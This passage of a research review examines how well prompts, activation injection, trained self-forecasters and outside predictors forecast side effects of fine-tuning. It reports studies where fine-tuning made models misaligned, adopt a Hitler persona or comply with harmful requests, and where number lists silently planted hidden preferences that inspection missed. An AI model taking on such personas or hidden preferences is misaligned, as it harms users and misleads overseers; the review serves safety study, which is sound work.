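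Fine-tuning on harmful answers lowered the share of aligned replies by 12 percentage points, compared with fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions. Putting harmful answers in the prompt produced little or no change compared with putting correct ones there. The test would usually have detected a drop of 2.5 points. A forecast based on the prompt would therefore have missed the drop caused by fine-tuning.

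Both results come from Qwen with step-by-step reasoning on, which hid most of the effect of fine-tuning. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned model's drop was 43 points. When only three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the drop was 30 points with reasoning off but about 1 point with it on, too small to distinguish from noise. Someone who saw no effect from the prompt and checked that forecast with reasoning on would have wrongly concluded that this training run was harmless.

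The comparison is also lopsided, because the model trained on sixty times as many examples as it read. This may matter a great deal, since models don't respond to examples gradually. Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that behavior follows an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grows. In simplified form,

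log-odds of the behavior = b + γNᵖ,

where b is the model's starting inclination, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of each, and p is below 1 if additional examples count for less and less. With invented values of b = −6 and p = 1, suppose each example adds 1 to the log-odds. The model then shows the behavior 5% of the time after three examples, 50% after six and 95% after nine. If each example adds only 0.01, a hundred of them leave the rate below 1%, but a thousand would raise it to 98%. A sample small enough for the prompt could show nothing even though the full dataset would have a large effect.

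Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning moves a model along this same scale by changing b. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then put contradicting facts in its prompt, such as that an AI has no eyes and needs no glasses. The contradicting facts recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data but only 14% after five, which fits the proposal. A prompt containing the 90 facts would be the same for both runs, so it would give the same forecast, even though the trained model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five.

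### Injecting the data instead of showing it

Bigelow and colleagues also found that adding a vector to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, shifts the S-shaped curve. This suggests that researchers could also expose a model to a dataset by compressing the data into a vector and adding it to the activations while the model answers. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) describes such a method.

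They start by running the untrained model over the training examples. At each layer l, they record the activations h at the last token of each example and average them over all n examples:

h̄⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

They then ask the same untrained model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is. As it processes the question, they replace the activations a at every layer with

ã⁽ˡ⁾ = a⁽ˡ⁾ + s h̄⁽ˡ⁾,

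where s sets the strength of the injection. Finally, they sample ten answers per question and count how many name, say, the panda. That share is the forecast. Persona vectors, a related technique, need contrasting examples of a trait that the researcher has chosen in advance, but this method needs only the training data.

Wang and colleagues ran their tests mainly on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it. To create such data, researchers prompt a model to love pandas, have it continue lists of numbers, and filter out anything that hints at the animal. A training example might continue "195, 323, 338" with "343, 358, 373". Reading these examples reveals little about the preference. A keyword search found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o, even after Wang and colleagues explained subliminal learning and described the kinds of signal to look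 for.

For Qwen3-14B, the forecasts and outcomes were as follows:

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The panda and UK forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast correctly predicts an increase, but only about a seventh of its actual size, and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted a panda preference of 23.2%, but fine-tuning produced 63.4%.

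The method's wrong prediction for New York is partly excusable, because fine-tuning on ordinary control data reduced the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. Most of the fall therefore had nothing to do with the hidden signal, and the biased data raised the preference by 2.6 points compared with the control. But a developer wants to know what the trained model will do, and the method also failed to predict the fall on the control data.

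### Direction, size and cost

Wang and colleagues write that their method captures both the direction and the magnitude of these changes. Their table supports only the claim about direction, and one of the four forecasts has the wrong direction. The forecast changes all lie between +7 and +13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. Adding 10 points to every starting value would have been about as accurate.

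The choice of injection strength also favors the method. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and kept what they call the best result, described in an appendix as the largest strength at which the model remained coherent. Choosing the strongest visible shift makes the method likely to forecast "more" whatever the data contain. The Reagan results at fixed strengths are more reassuring, because adding the vector raised the preference and subtracting it lowered it.

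The safety results are weaker. Wang and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to break its safeguards. The rate was 40.75% before training. After they fine-tuned the model on each of four datasets, the rate rose to between 41.85% and 47.85%, and the method correctly predicted a rise for all four. But its forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. They also put the datasets mostly in the wrong order. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate most, but the method forecast the highest rate for general instructions with no safety content.

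For one of the four sets, which contains harmless instructions on safety topics, subtracting the vector raised the unsafe rate to 48%, slightly more than adding it did. At least part of that increase must come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the data contain. Injecting random vectors lowered the rate to about 36%, so disturbance alone doesn't always make the model less safe.

The outcomes vary more than a single percentage can show. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) shows that hidden preferences weaken or vanish if the system prompt, the standing instruction given to the model, differs between training and testing. The title makes the stronger claim that the effect comes from LoRA, which Wang and colleagues used for all their preference runs. Another title, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), suggests that the injection may work on these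 datasets because fine-tuning teaches the model something close to a fixed addition to its activations. If so, the method could do well on the panda preference but poorly on side effects that arise in another way.

Neither reading the data nor injecting them shows how strongly training will change the model's behavior. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in one domain under many settings and compared how often the resulting behavior appeared inside and outside that domain. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line. Changes in learning rate and training duration mostly moved a model along this line, so gentler training reduced the side effect outside the domain mainly by also teaching less of the intended behavior within it. Training only some of the layers could change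 the slope. A forecaster who ignores these settings may be able to predict the direction of the change but have little idea of its size.

The injection takes much less time than fine-tuning. For the panda data on Qwen3-14B, it took 449 seconds on one GPU, against 2,519 for fine-tuning, a saving of just over half an hour. On Gemma 3 12B, it took 708 seconds against 7,371. It also needs little data. At a strength of 1, the Reagan forecast was 15.6% with four examples and 16.6% with 256. However, every example in these sets carried the hidden preference, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder. For short runs like these, a developer might reasonably prefer to fine-tune the model and measure the actual result. The time savings would matter more for long runs or for screening many datasets, where even a rough indication of direction could help decide which to inspect.

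### Whose forecast is it?

Chen and colleagues also put 100 training examples in the target model's prompt, but they asked the model for a probability, and its self-forecasts ranked cases worse than chance. A forecast stated in words depends on what the model can work out and report about the data. When the model instead acts out its answer, or a researcher injects the data into its activations, the forecast depends on how its weights respond to the data, and the model may be unable to describe some of those responses.

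When a model acts out the effects of fine-tuning from examples in its prompt, it makes no use of what it knows about fine-tuning. A model that has read about emergent misalignment could predict in words that training on insecure code will cause it, yet still give harmless answers with that code in its prompt. Researchers can train a model to make its prompted answers match those of its fine-tuned version, but that is a further intervention.

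Whether either method counts as self-forecasting depends on the definition. With examples in the prompt, the target model produces the answers, but it makes no claim about its future behavior, and only the researcher treats the answers as a forecast. The injection is even less like self-forecasting, because a model answering a prompt cannot average its own activations over a dataset and add them back in. An outsider has to do this and then use the target's answers to make the forecast. Neither method shows privileged access, because an outsider can run the same procedure on the target.

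The target model's weights might still help forecast its behavior in ways another model's weights would not. Cross-prediction, which compares one model's forecasts with another's outcomes, could test this for both methods. Wang and colleagues tested three models but don't report this comparison, so their results don't show whether the forecasts capture anything specific to each model or only what the data would do to most models.

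## Can a model be trained to forecast its own fine-tuning?

Putting training examples in a model's prompt often doesn't change its answers the way fine-tuning on them would. Researchers can try to close this gap by training the model to answer, when shown the examples in its prompt, as it would after being fine-tuned on them. Tianyi Qiu tried this in Meta-SFT, an Anthropic Fellows Program project mentored by Alex Cloud and Fabien Roger. The write-up describes the study as preliminary. It dates from December 2025 at the earliest, because it reuses test cases from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a paper from that month on surprising effects of fine-tuning.

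Without training in forecasting, models seem to predict the side effects of fine-tuning only slightly better than chance. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether fine-tuning on one trait, such as cooperation, would raise, lower or not change another, such as spitefulness. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between its predictions and the measured changes was 0.23.

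### One training step

Suppose we want a model to forecast how training on bad career advice would affect its financial advice. Qiu's team first fine-tunes a copy of the model on career questions with harmful answers. They then ask the copy how much to invest, and it answers, "Go all-in on the stock market." They ask the original model the same question, with a random sample of the career examples in its prompt. It might reply that it can't give unethical advice. Training then adjusts the original model's weights to make the copy's answer more likely when those examples are in the prompt.

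If we assume the usual SFT loss, as the name Meta-SFT suggests, each step lowers

loss(φ) = − Σₜ log p(aₜ | S, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁; φ), with a drawn from p(a | q; θ + τᵢ).

S is a sample of examples from domain i (career advice), q is a question from domain j (finance), and a is the answer from the copy, whose weights are θ + τᵢ. The forecaster's weights φ start equal to the original weights θ. The copy has already trained on the examples, so it answers q without them in its prompt, while the forecaster has only S to work from. Training repeats this step over many pairs of domains.

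Qiu gives several reasons to expect this to work. One is that fine-tuning may push a model towards one of a limited number of characters, such as a reckless adviser, so identifying the character would give a rough forecast. But that wouldn't require self-knowledge, since any model that has read about reckless advisers could make the same forecast. Qiu also suggests that models can already introspect and only need training to use this ability, which should take less data than learning a new one. This is harder to believe, given how poorly models without such training predict even their present behavior.

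### The domains and the baselines

Each main experiment uses 100 domains, with 50 for training the forecaster and 50 held out. Every domain used to fine-tune the copy is paired with every domain of test questions, which gives 10,000 pairs. The forecaster trains on the 2,500 pairs in which both domains come from the first 50. The test uses the other 7,500, in which at least one domain is new. Pairs with a new fine-tuning domain and a familiar question domain resemble the situation of a developer with a new dataset and a standard set of safety tests.

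The 2,500 training pairs require only 50 fine-tuning runs, because each fine-tuned copy can answer questions from all 50 domains. Once the forecaster is trained, each new forecast only requires running it on a prompt. Qiu hopes to spread the compute used for the original runs over many such forecasts.

In the advice experiments, a judging model scores the evilness of answers from 0 to 100. The forecast error is the root-mean-square difference, over all pairs, between the score of the forecast answers and that of the fine-tuned copy's answers. An error of 10 means that forecasts typically miss by about 10 points. A forecaster could have a low error while recommending different investments from the copy, because the error only measures whether it predicts the right level of harm.

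The team compare the forecaster with four references. The first is the true answers, adjusted for chance variation in which questions the team sampled. This gives the best score any forecaster could expect. Another is the original model with the same examples in its prompt, which shows how much Meta-SFT improves on in-context learning (ICL) without training.

The other two references use the true answers but discard some information. The question-only baseline (GT-EvalOnly) pools the answers to questions from one domain across all the fine-tuned copies and shuffles them. It reflects, for example, how harmful the answers to finance questions usually are after fine-tuning, but ignores which dataset each copy was trained on. Qiu compares it to a developer who can afford to fine-tune only one model and uses its results for every dataset. The data-only baseline (GT-TrainOnly) instead pools each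 copy's answers across all the question domains, so it reflects how harmful that copy's answers are overall but ignores what each question is about.

Here is an example with invented evilness scores:

| Copy fine-tuned on | Finance questions | Cooking questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Career advice** | 60 | 40 |
| **Travel advice** | 30 | 10 |

The question-only baseline averages 45 for finance and 25 for cooking, so it is off by 15 points in every cell. The data-only baseline averages 50 for the career copy and 20 for the travel copy, so it is off by 10. Both baselines are fairly hard to beat, because they use real fine-tuning results for the held-out pairs, which the forecaster has never seen.

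A forecaster could still beat both without knowing how particular domains are related. The average score in the table is 35. Training on career advice adds 15 points and training on travel advice subtracts 15, while finance questions add 10 and cooking questions subtract 10. Adding these effects to the average gives all four scores exactly, so a forecaster would only need to judge how bad the training examples are and how readily each type of question produces bad advice. Qiu's comparison doesn't include a baseline that adds the two effects. Such a baseline would test whether the forecaster had learned anything more, such as why bad career advice should affect financial advice more than cooking advice.

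### Results on advice and trivia

After Meta-SFT, Qwen-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, forecast evilness more accurately than untrained ICL and both pooled baselines in all three groups of held-out pairs, and only the true answers did better. The distribution of its forecast scores also matched that of the actual outcomes.

The much smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B did worse than both pooled baselines, largely because its forecasts had the wrong distribution of scores. When measured by correlation, which ignores such errors of scale, it did better than the data-only baseline but worse than the question-only one.

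However, this test provides little evidence about whether such a small model can learn to forecast. The question-only baseline was nearly perfect, which means that the copies' answers depended on the question and hardly at all on which domain they had trained on. It is as if both rows of the invented table had the same numbers. Reading the training examples can't help a forecaster if the choice of dataset makes no difference, so Qiu rightly treats this experiment as uninformative.

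Both advice experiments used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. This may have made the task easier. Hunter and colleagues compared the side effects of fine-tuning with those of putting eight examples in the prompt. The correlation between the two was 0.67 for Qwen3.5-9B-Base but only 0.16 for the assistant version of the same model. Meta-SFT may therefore have to correct for a larger difference between prompting and fine-tuning in assistant models, the kind developers usually want forecasts for.

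Qiu's main worry about the advice results is that the outcomes were too easy to predict, because after a few examples one can notice that bad advice in one domain leads to bad advice in others. The team therefore built a second set of domains from trivial beliefs and preferences, such as how the model apologizes, how many books it reads a year and which job it dreams of. Fine-tuning on one of these sometimes affected another. For instance, a model trained to say it dreams of being an artist was more likely to say it handles stress with creative activities.

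For these domains, the team trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. It outperformed untrained ICL, and Qiu describes the results as good on error and "not bad" on correlation. These domains are a harder test than the advice domains because a forecaster can't do well just by judging how evil the examples are. But people could probably have guessed the link between artists and creative hobbies too, and the team didn't test whether they could.

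### Danzig and the aggressive countries

Another example is harder to forecast. Each training prompt requests the name of a place somehow related to a number, and each answer is the old German name of a city now in Poland or Russia. For 91, the answer is Danzig, now Gdańsk. The numbers are random, so the only pattern is in the names. The test questions are which country suffers most from aggression and which behaves too aggressively. The model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sampled at a temperature near zero.

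| | Suffers most from aggression | Overly aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **After fine-tuning on the place names** | Poland | Germany |
| **Untrained, with examples in the prompt** | Ukraine | Russia |
| **Meta-SFT forecaster** | Belgium | Montenegro |

Fine-tuning on the place names seems to have moved the model's answers from present-day politics to the Second World War. Both of the forecaster's answers are wrong. Belgium at least suggests an earlier period, since Germany invaded it in both world wars, but it's hard to see how Montenegro fits.

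The forecaster's move away from Ukraine and Russia could mean that it had partly worked out the effect of the data, but its earlier training on other pairs of domains could also have changed its answers by itself. To check, the team would have to ask it the same two questions without the place names in its prompt. If it still answered Belgium and Montenegro, the place names would not have caused the change.

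Unlike the held-out domains in the main experiments, this dataset differed in kind from anything in the forecaster's training. It is only one example, so the failure doesn't show that Meta-SFT cannot transfer to new kinds of data. A success also wouldn't have shown that the forecaster could predict what people can't, because, as Qiu points out, using German names for cities that are now Polish already hints at the war.

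### Looking for surprises

Meta-SFT would be most useful for forecasting side effects that people don't foresee, so Qiu's team looked for some to test it on. They tried the nine cases from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, as well as pairs of domains that reverse each other, such as cause to effect and effect to cause. They also fine-tuned on harmless details about historical figures like Hitler and Marie Curie, such as a favorite composer, and checked whether the model took on the rest of the person's character. Other sets involved broad personas, such as a Victorian, or habits of thought applied to chess and moral philosophy.

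None of these produced side effects that a person couldn't have predicted, so the forecaster had no surprising behavior to forecast. The team only had time to try models of up to 14 billion parameters. Qiu suspects that these were too small, since the original experiments used much larger ones.

Size may not be the whole explanation, because Hunter and colleagues found a fairly surprising side effect in two models with 9 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of cooperation made all three more willing to comply with harmful requests and lowered their scores for agreeableness and caring about the user. A forecast based on how these traits correlate in people predicted the opposite. Datasets like this could provide a harder test for Meta-SFT without requiring larger models. So could the datasets that Ye and colleagues have produced in bulk for their surprising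 side effects, if smaller models show the same effects.

Qiu also proposes looking for the datasets on which untrained ICL and fine-tuning disagree most, and training the forecaster on those. This would avoid using fine-tuning runs on cases the model can already predict from its prompt.

### How far the training might carry over

The held-out domains in the advice experiments resemble the training ones. A forecaster that has practiced on bad career advice and is tested on bad schooling advice has mostly seen that kind of dataset before. A developer might instead have a dataset of coding problems or customer-service chats.

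Experiments that train models to forecast other things give mixed evidence on how much this matters. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained copies of a reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to predict whether the original would repeat its answer if given the same prompt again. They trained one forecaster on math problems and factual claims, then tested it on logic puzzles. The rank correlation between its predictions and the results was only 0.005, but rose to 0.438 after at most about 600 further training steps on logic puzzles. Forecasters for some other tasks transferred much better.

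More varied training data may help. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds its training data from thousands of odd behaviors, found mainly in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own responses. Their predictions improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on questions with a planted hint, a type of test that was not in the training data.

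Each of these investigations cost about one to two dollars, so the researchers could collect many of them. A similarly varied collection for Meta-SFT would need a separate fine-tuning run for each dataset, and probably some runs with no side effect, so that the forecaster doesn't learn to predict one every time. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained also had an easier task, which was to predict the effect of a prompt edit.

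### Would another model have learned the same thing?

Qiu's team did not train a second model on the same answers, so their results don't show that the forecaster used any knowledge of itself. It may have learned how models in general respond to bad advice, which Llama might have learned equally well from Qwen's answers. Binder and colleagues included this control when they tested whether models could predict their own present behavior.

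If Qwen predicted the effects of its own fine-tuning better than Llama did, the reason might simply be that Qwen and its fine-tuned copy start with the same weights. After a short run, the two will tend to produce similar wording and opinions, even if Qwen can't predict what training changes. A fairer comparison would score how well each forecaster predicts the difference between the original model's answers and the copy's. This would matter less for evilness scores if the original scored near zero on every domain, but it would matter a lot for preferences, which a model has before any fine-tuning.

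The choice of second model also matters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to the claims of Binder and colleagues that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves. The researchers who raised this objection found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would explain. Ruling out the same explanation for Meta-SFT would require comparisons with close relatives of the target, such as a Qwen model of a different size, as well as a more distant model like Llama.

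A much simpler predictor might also match the forecaster's accuracy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined several tests of models' self-reports and found that a linear probe over input embeddings matched the models' own performance. Such a probe is a simple statistical predictor that uses a numerical representation of the text. For Meta-SFT, one could train a probe to predict the evilness score from the examples and the test question. If it did as well as the forecaster, there would be little reason to think that the forecaster had simulated its own training.

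Levy and colleagues tested whether starting from the target's weights helps, but compared them only with random weights. On a task where the forecaster had to predict how removing parts of a prompt would change the answer, the rank correlation was 0.723 with OLMo's weights and 0.534 with random weights. A network with random weights has to learn language from scratch, so a comparison with another trained model was needed to show whether OLMo's own weights gave an advantage. Without being trained to forecast, OLMo was worse at forecasting from its own reasoning than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it had no obvious advantage at the start.

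### Training a forecaster changes it

Meta-SFT also changes the model that makes the forecasts. The recorded answers come from copies of the original model, with weights θ + τᵢ. After training, the forecaster has weights φ. If we fine-tuned the forecaster itself on the same career advice, we would get

φ + τᵢ(φ), instead of θ + τᵢ(θ).

Fine-tuning the trained forecaster starts from different weights than fine-tuning the original model, and it also changes them differently, because the gradient at each step depends on the current weights. A forecast that is accurate for the original model may therefore be wrong for the forecaster. If a self-forecast must come from the target model itself, the trained forecaster is an outside predictor of the original, though a very closely related one. Qiu's team tested it only on forecasts of the original model's fine-tuning.

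The content of the training may make this worse, because in the advice experiments the forecaster is trained to give thousands of harmful answers, which is roughly how researchers produce emergent misalignment. The harmful examples in its prompt might limit the damage, since the model could learn to give such answers only when its prompt contains such examples. Hunter and colleagues cite work on a similar technique called inoculation prompting, where training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behavior and the trained model misbehaves less elsewhere. But someone would have to check whether the damage is limited before using the forecaster as an ordinary assistant.

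In practice, a developer can avoid the problem by keeping both models. The trained copy makes the forecasts, and the developer fine-tunes and deploys the original. Levy and colleagues use this arrangement for OLMo. The developer could also put the forecasting skill in an adapter and remove it before deployment. Yoshida and colleagues use a removable adapter for models that describe changes after fine-tuning.

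Making the forecaster predict its own fine-tuning is harder. One could fine-tune copies of the forecaster on all the domains, record their answers and train the forecaster again on those answers. This would change the forecaster once more, so the process would have to be repeated until another round made little difference. Blandfort and Pawar found that Gemma came close to such a fixed point after one round of training to describe its present behavior, while Llama did not. With Meta-SFT, each round would require another 50 fine-tuning runs for the training domains alone, and the process might not settle.

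Testing a self-forecast doesn't require reaching a fixed point, however. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes training a network to predict the effects of interventions on its own components, then freezing it before running the test interventions. The same procedure would work for Meta-SFT. Researchers could freeze the trained forecaster, record its predictions for several new datasets, and only then fine-tune copies of it on those datasets. The forecasts would be about the model that made them, even if it had been trained to forecast a slightly different one.

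## Do outside predictors do better than the model itself?

When Chen and colleagues asked target models to forecast how fine-tuning would change their own behavior, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, no better than guessing. The study's best outside predictor reached 0.801 on the same 426 test cases. The gap is large, but the two kinds of forecaster also differ in ways other than whose fine-tuning they forecast.

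### Four numbers and a regression

Chen and colleagues call their predictor the decomposed forecaster because it splits the forecast into parts. First, an auditor (GPT-5) uses search and sampling tools to examine the 1,000 training examples, usually reading 100 to 200 of them. It then writes a report of at most 200 words on anything in them that could teach a model to misbehave. The auditor is not told which model or which failure the forecast concerns. For the flattering business advice, it estimated that 98–100% of the replies validated the user's premise and that 60–70% gave hedged approval to risky or ethically dubious tactics. It also looked for hidden triggers (cues in the prompt that switch on bad behavior) and found none.

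Gemini 2.5 Pro then gets this report, a few of the raw examples and the definition of one failure, such as deception. It scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model towards that failure. A high score means the bad behavior looks consistent and deliberate, like a trait a model could adopt, and a low score means it looks like scattered mistakes. The forecaster uses the average score from five readings.

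The reader does this for all 16 failures in the benchmark, and the highest score is used as a measure of breadth. The idea is that emergent misalignment comes from a generally bad persona, so data that strongly teaches one failure tends to cause others too. Across datasets, the highest score correlated at +0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after fine-tuning.

The other two numbers need no reading of the data. One is the failure's base rate in earlier fine-tuning runs, and the other is how often the target already picks the bad answer before training. A logistic regression combines all four into a probability:

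p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −1.97 + 0.96F + 2.40M − 0.50C − 0.19R.

F is the failure's base rate, C is the coherence score for that failure, M is the highest coherence score for any failure, and R is the target's prior rate. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average over the training cases, so 0 means average.

Suppose a failure is one standard deviation more common than average (F = 1), and the target's prior rate is average (R = 0). If the dataset is one standard deviation above average on both coherence measures, then z = −1.97 + 0.96 + 2.40 − 0.50 = 0.89, and the forecast is 71%. An average dataset gives z = −1.01 and a forecast of 27%, and a dataset one standard deviation below average on both measures gives 5%. The target's prior rate matters much less. Raising it to one standard deviation above average would lower the 71% forecast only to 67%.

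C and M have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can hardly separate their effects, and their weights should be interpreted together. The negative weight on C alone is not evidence that data that coherently teach deception make deception less likely. When Chen and colleagues refitted the regression on the same cases, the AUROC was 0.802 without C, 0.809 without M, and 0.797 with both. The test therefore provides little support for breadth as a separate factor. The reader seems to have given each dataset much the same score for every failure, in effect rating how harmful the dataset was overall.

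That rating is still useful. Removing both coherence scores lowers the AUROC to 0.736. Among cases that concern the same failure, where the base rate can't help, it falls from about 0.80 to 0.70. Removing the base rate instead lowers the overall AUROC more, to 0.655.

Chen and colleagues fitted the regression to 2,336 cases from the 12 weaker models in the benchmark, then tested it on the five strongest models with nine datasets not used in the fitting. More flexible methods, such as gradient-boosted trees, did worse on these stronger models (AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, against 0.79 for the regression). The result also depends on which models and datasets are in the test set, with the AUROC ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits.

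### Ranking the cases

Chen and colleagues tested several other forecasters on the same cases. The table shows which were given results from earlier fine-tuning runs, either in their prompt or through training.

| Forecaster | Had results from earlier runs? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | yes | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the same four numbers | yes | 0.785 |
| Frontier models with results from weaker models | yes | 0.72–0.76 |
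| Base rate of the failure alone | yes | 0.713 |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes | yes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models asked directly | no | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, untrained | no | 0.553 |
| Inkling, trained on reasoning traces | yes | 0.542 |
| Target models forecasting themselves | no | 0.448 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt contained the same four numbers, along with the 100 training examples that the directly prompted models received. Given these numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases about as well as the regression did. Its AUROC was 0.016 lower, which is less than one standard error (0.027).

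In weak-model transfer, the forecaster sees a table of how weaker models changed after fine-tuning on the same dataset. This raised the AUROC of three frontier models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven gave no further benefit. A developer could therefore fine-tune one small model and use the result to forecast how a larger one would change. The decomposed forecaster did better than weak-model transfer without using any results from the test datasets.

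The decomposed forecaster beat two simpler rules that also use past results. One predicts a failure if it appeared in more than half of the weaker models trained on the same dataset. The other ignores the dataset and predicts a failure if it appeared in most of the earlier runs.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Inkling, an open-weights model from Thinking Machines Lab, to make forecasts by training it on the outcomes of earlier runs. This raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682, still below that of the base rate alone. Inkling learned from the same kind of record as the regression, so access to past outcomes doesn't guarantee a good forecaster.

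The version trained on reasoning traces had too few examples of the failure. Untrained Inkling made up to 20 attempts at a trace for each case, and Chen and colleagues kept the best one if its squared error was below 0.25, meaning that its forecast was on the right side of 50%. Because untrained Inkling tended to give low probabilities, it produced an acceptable trace for 87% of the cases without the failure but only 34% of those with it. As a result, only 12% of the training traces were for cases where the failure had appeared, compared with about a quarter of all the training cases. This imbalance would teach a model to forecast too low however good its reasoning was, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task.

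### Getting the probabilities right

The forecasters differ more in their Brier scores. On this test, a constant answer close to the overall failure rate scores about 0.17, predicting the base rate for each failure scores 0.153, and the decomposed forecaster scores 0.134. So about half of the decomposed forecaster's improvement over a constant answer comes from knowing how common each failure is.

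GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers, scores 0.206, which is worse than the constant answer, although it ranks the cases nearly as well as the regression does. Inkling scores 0.190 before training, 0.165 after training on outcomes, and 0.177 after training on reasoning traces. Both kinds of training improved its probabilities, but only training on outcomes improved its ranking.

Another check groups forecasts of similar size and compares each group's average forecast with how often the failure appeared. The average gap was 0.05 for the decomposed forecaster and 0.11 to 0.12 for frontier models asked directly. Part of this advantage may come from the threshold for counting a change. The regression learned from outcomes that already reflected the threshold, while the prompted models had only a description of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference but did not test how much it matters.

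A developer who can't fit a full regression might get much of the benefit by recalibrating a language model's forecasts against past runs. For example, if outcomes the model forecast at 60% usually happened about 30% of the time, the developer could lower its 60% forecasts to 30%. Recalibration keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it could help GPT-5.6 Sol with the four numbers but do little for a self-forecaster that can't rank the cases.

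### What the comparison leaves open

Every forecaster with results from earlier runs has an AUROC of at least 0.68, except Inkling trained on reasoning traces, and no forecaster without those results exceeds 0.653. The decomposed forecaster was fitted to thousands of past outcomes, while the self-forecasters had none. Their low score therefore doesn't show that a model is worse placed than an outsider to forecast its own fine-tuning.

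It also relies on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the data, and some of the targets are much weaker models. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, has 9 billion parameters. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of past results, general ability and being an outsider.

The decomposed forecaster also succeeds without much information about the target model. Three of its four inputs are the same whichever model is being fine-tuned, and the fourth has a small weight. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. Its success suggests that such an estimate predicts fairly well on this benchmark, but doesn't show whether the target model could improve the forecast.

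Researchers could test that by adding the target's self-forecast to the regression as a fifth input. If the regression then fit new cases better, the self-forecast would contain information missing from the other four inputs. Adding a forecast by another model of similar ability would then show whether the improvement depended on the target forecasting its own behavior. Researchers could also have the target score the data as the reader, with the rest of the system unchanged.

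### A second test, with personality traits

Hunter and colleagues compared outside predictors with self-predictions on a different set of fine-tuning runs. They trained three models towards one trait at a time, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how each run changed 23 other traits. They scored each predictor by the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes.

| Predictor | Correlation |
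|---|---|
| Results of the same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Changes when a system prompt asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average change across the model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Changes after fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between the traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The third predictor ignores which trait the model is being trained on. To forecast how cooperation training will affect narcissism, it averages how much narcissism changed when the same model was trained on other traits. It still does much better than Claude Opus 5.5, just as the base rate beats every directly prompted model on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Fine-tuning often moves a model in a similar direction whatever the trait, so it is hard to predict a new change better than the average of past changes does.

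Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the models' changes somewhat better than the models themselves did. On the simpler question of whether a trait would rise, fall or stay about the same, it was right 64% of the time, against 60% for self-predictions. But Claude could read the test questions and the judge's scoring instructions, while the models got only the names and definitions of the traits or a few training examples. Claude also predicted the size of each change, while the models predicted only its direction. The figure of 0.35 is the best of several runs with different instructions, the lowest of which was about 0.21.

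Claude had these advantages and is a much stronger model, so we might have expected it to win by more. The smaller models may have partly compensated with self-knowledge, or the task may be hard for any predictor. Cross-prediction would help distinguish these explanations. Hunter and colleagues also did each fine-tuning run only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be chance.

### Reading the model's internal representations

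The predictors so far use text or behavior. Others use a model's activations. A persona vector, a technique that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025, represents a trait as a direction in those activations. To find the vector for honesty, for instance, researchers collect honest and dishonest responses to the same prompts, average the model's activations for each group and subtract:

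v = (mean activations, honest responses) − (mean activations, dishonest responses).

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors can predict side effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained four open models towards 49 of them, one value at a time. Some runs used SFT and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

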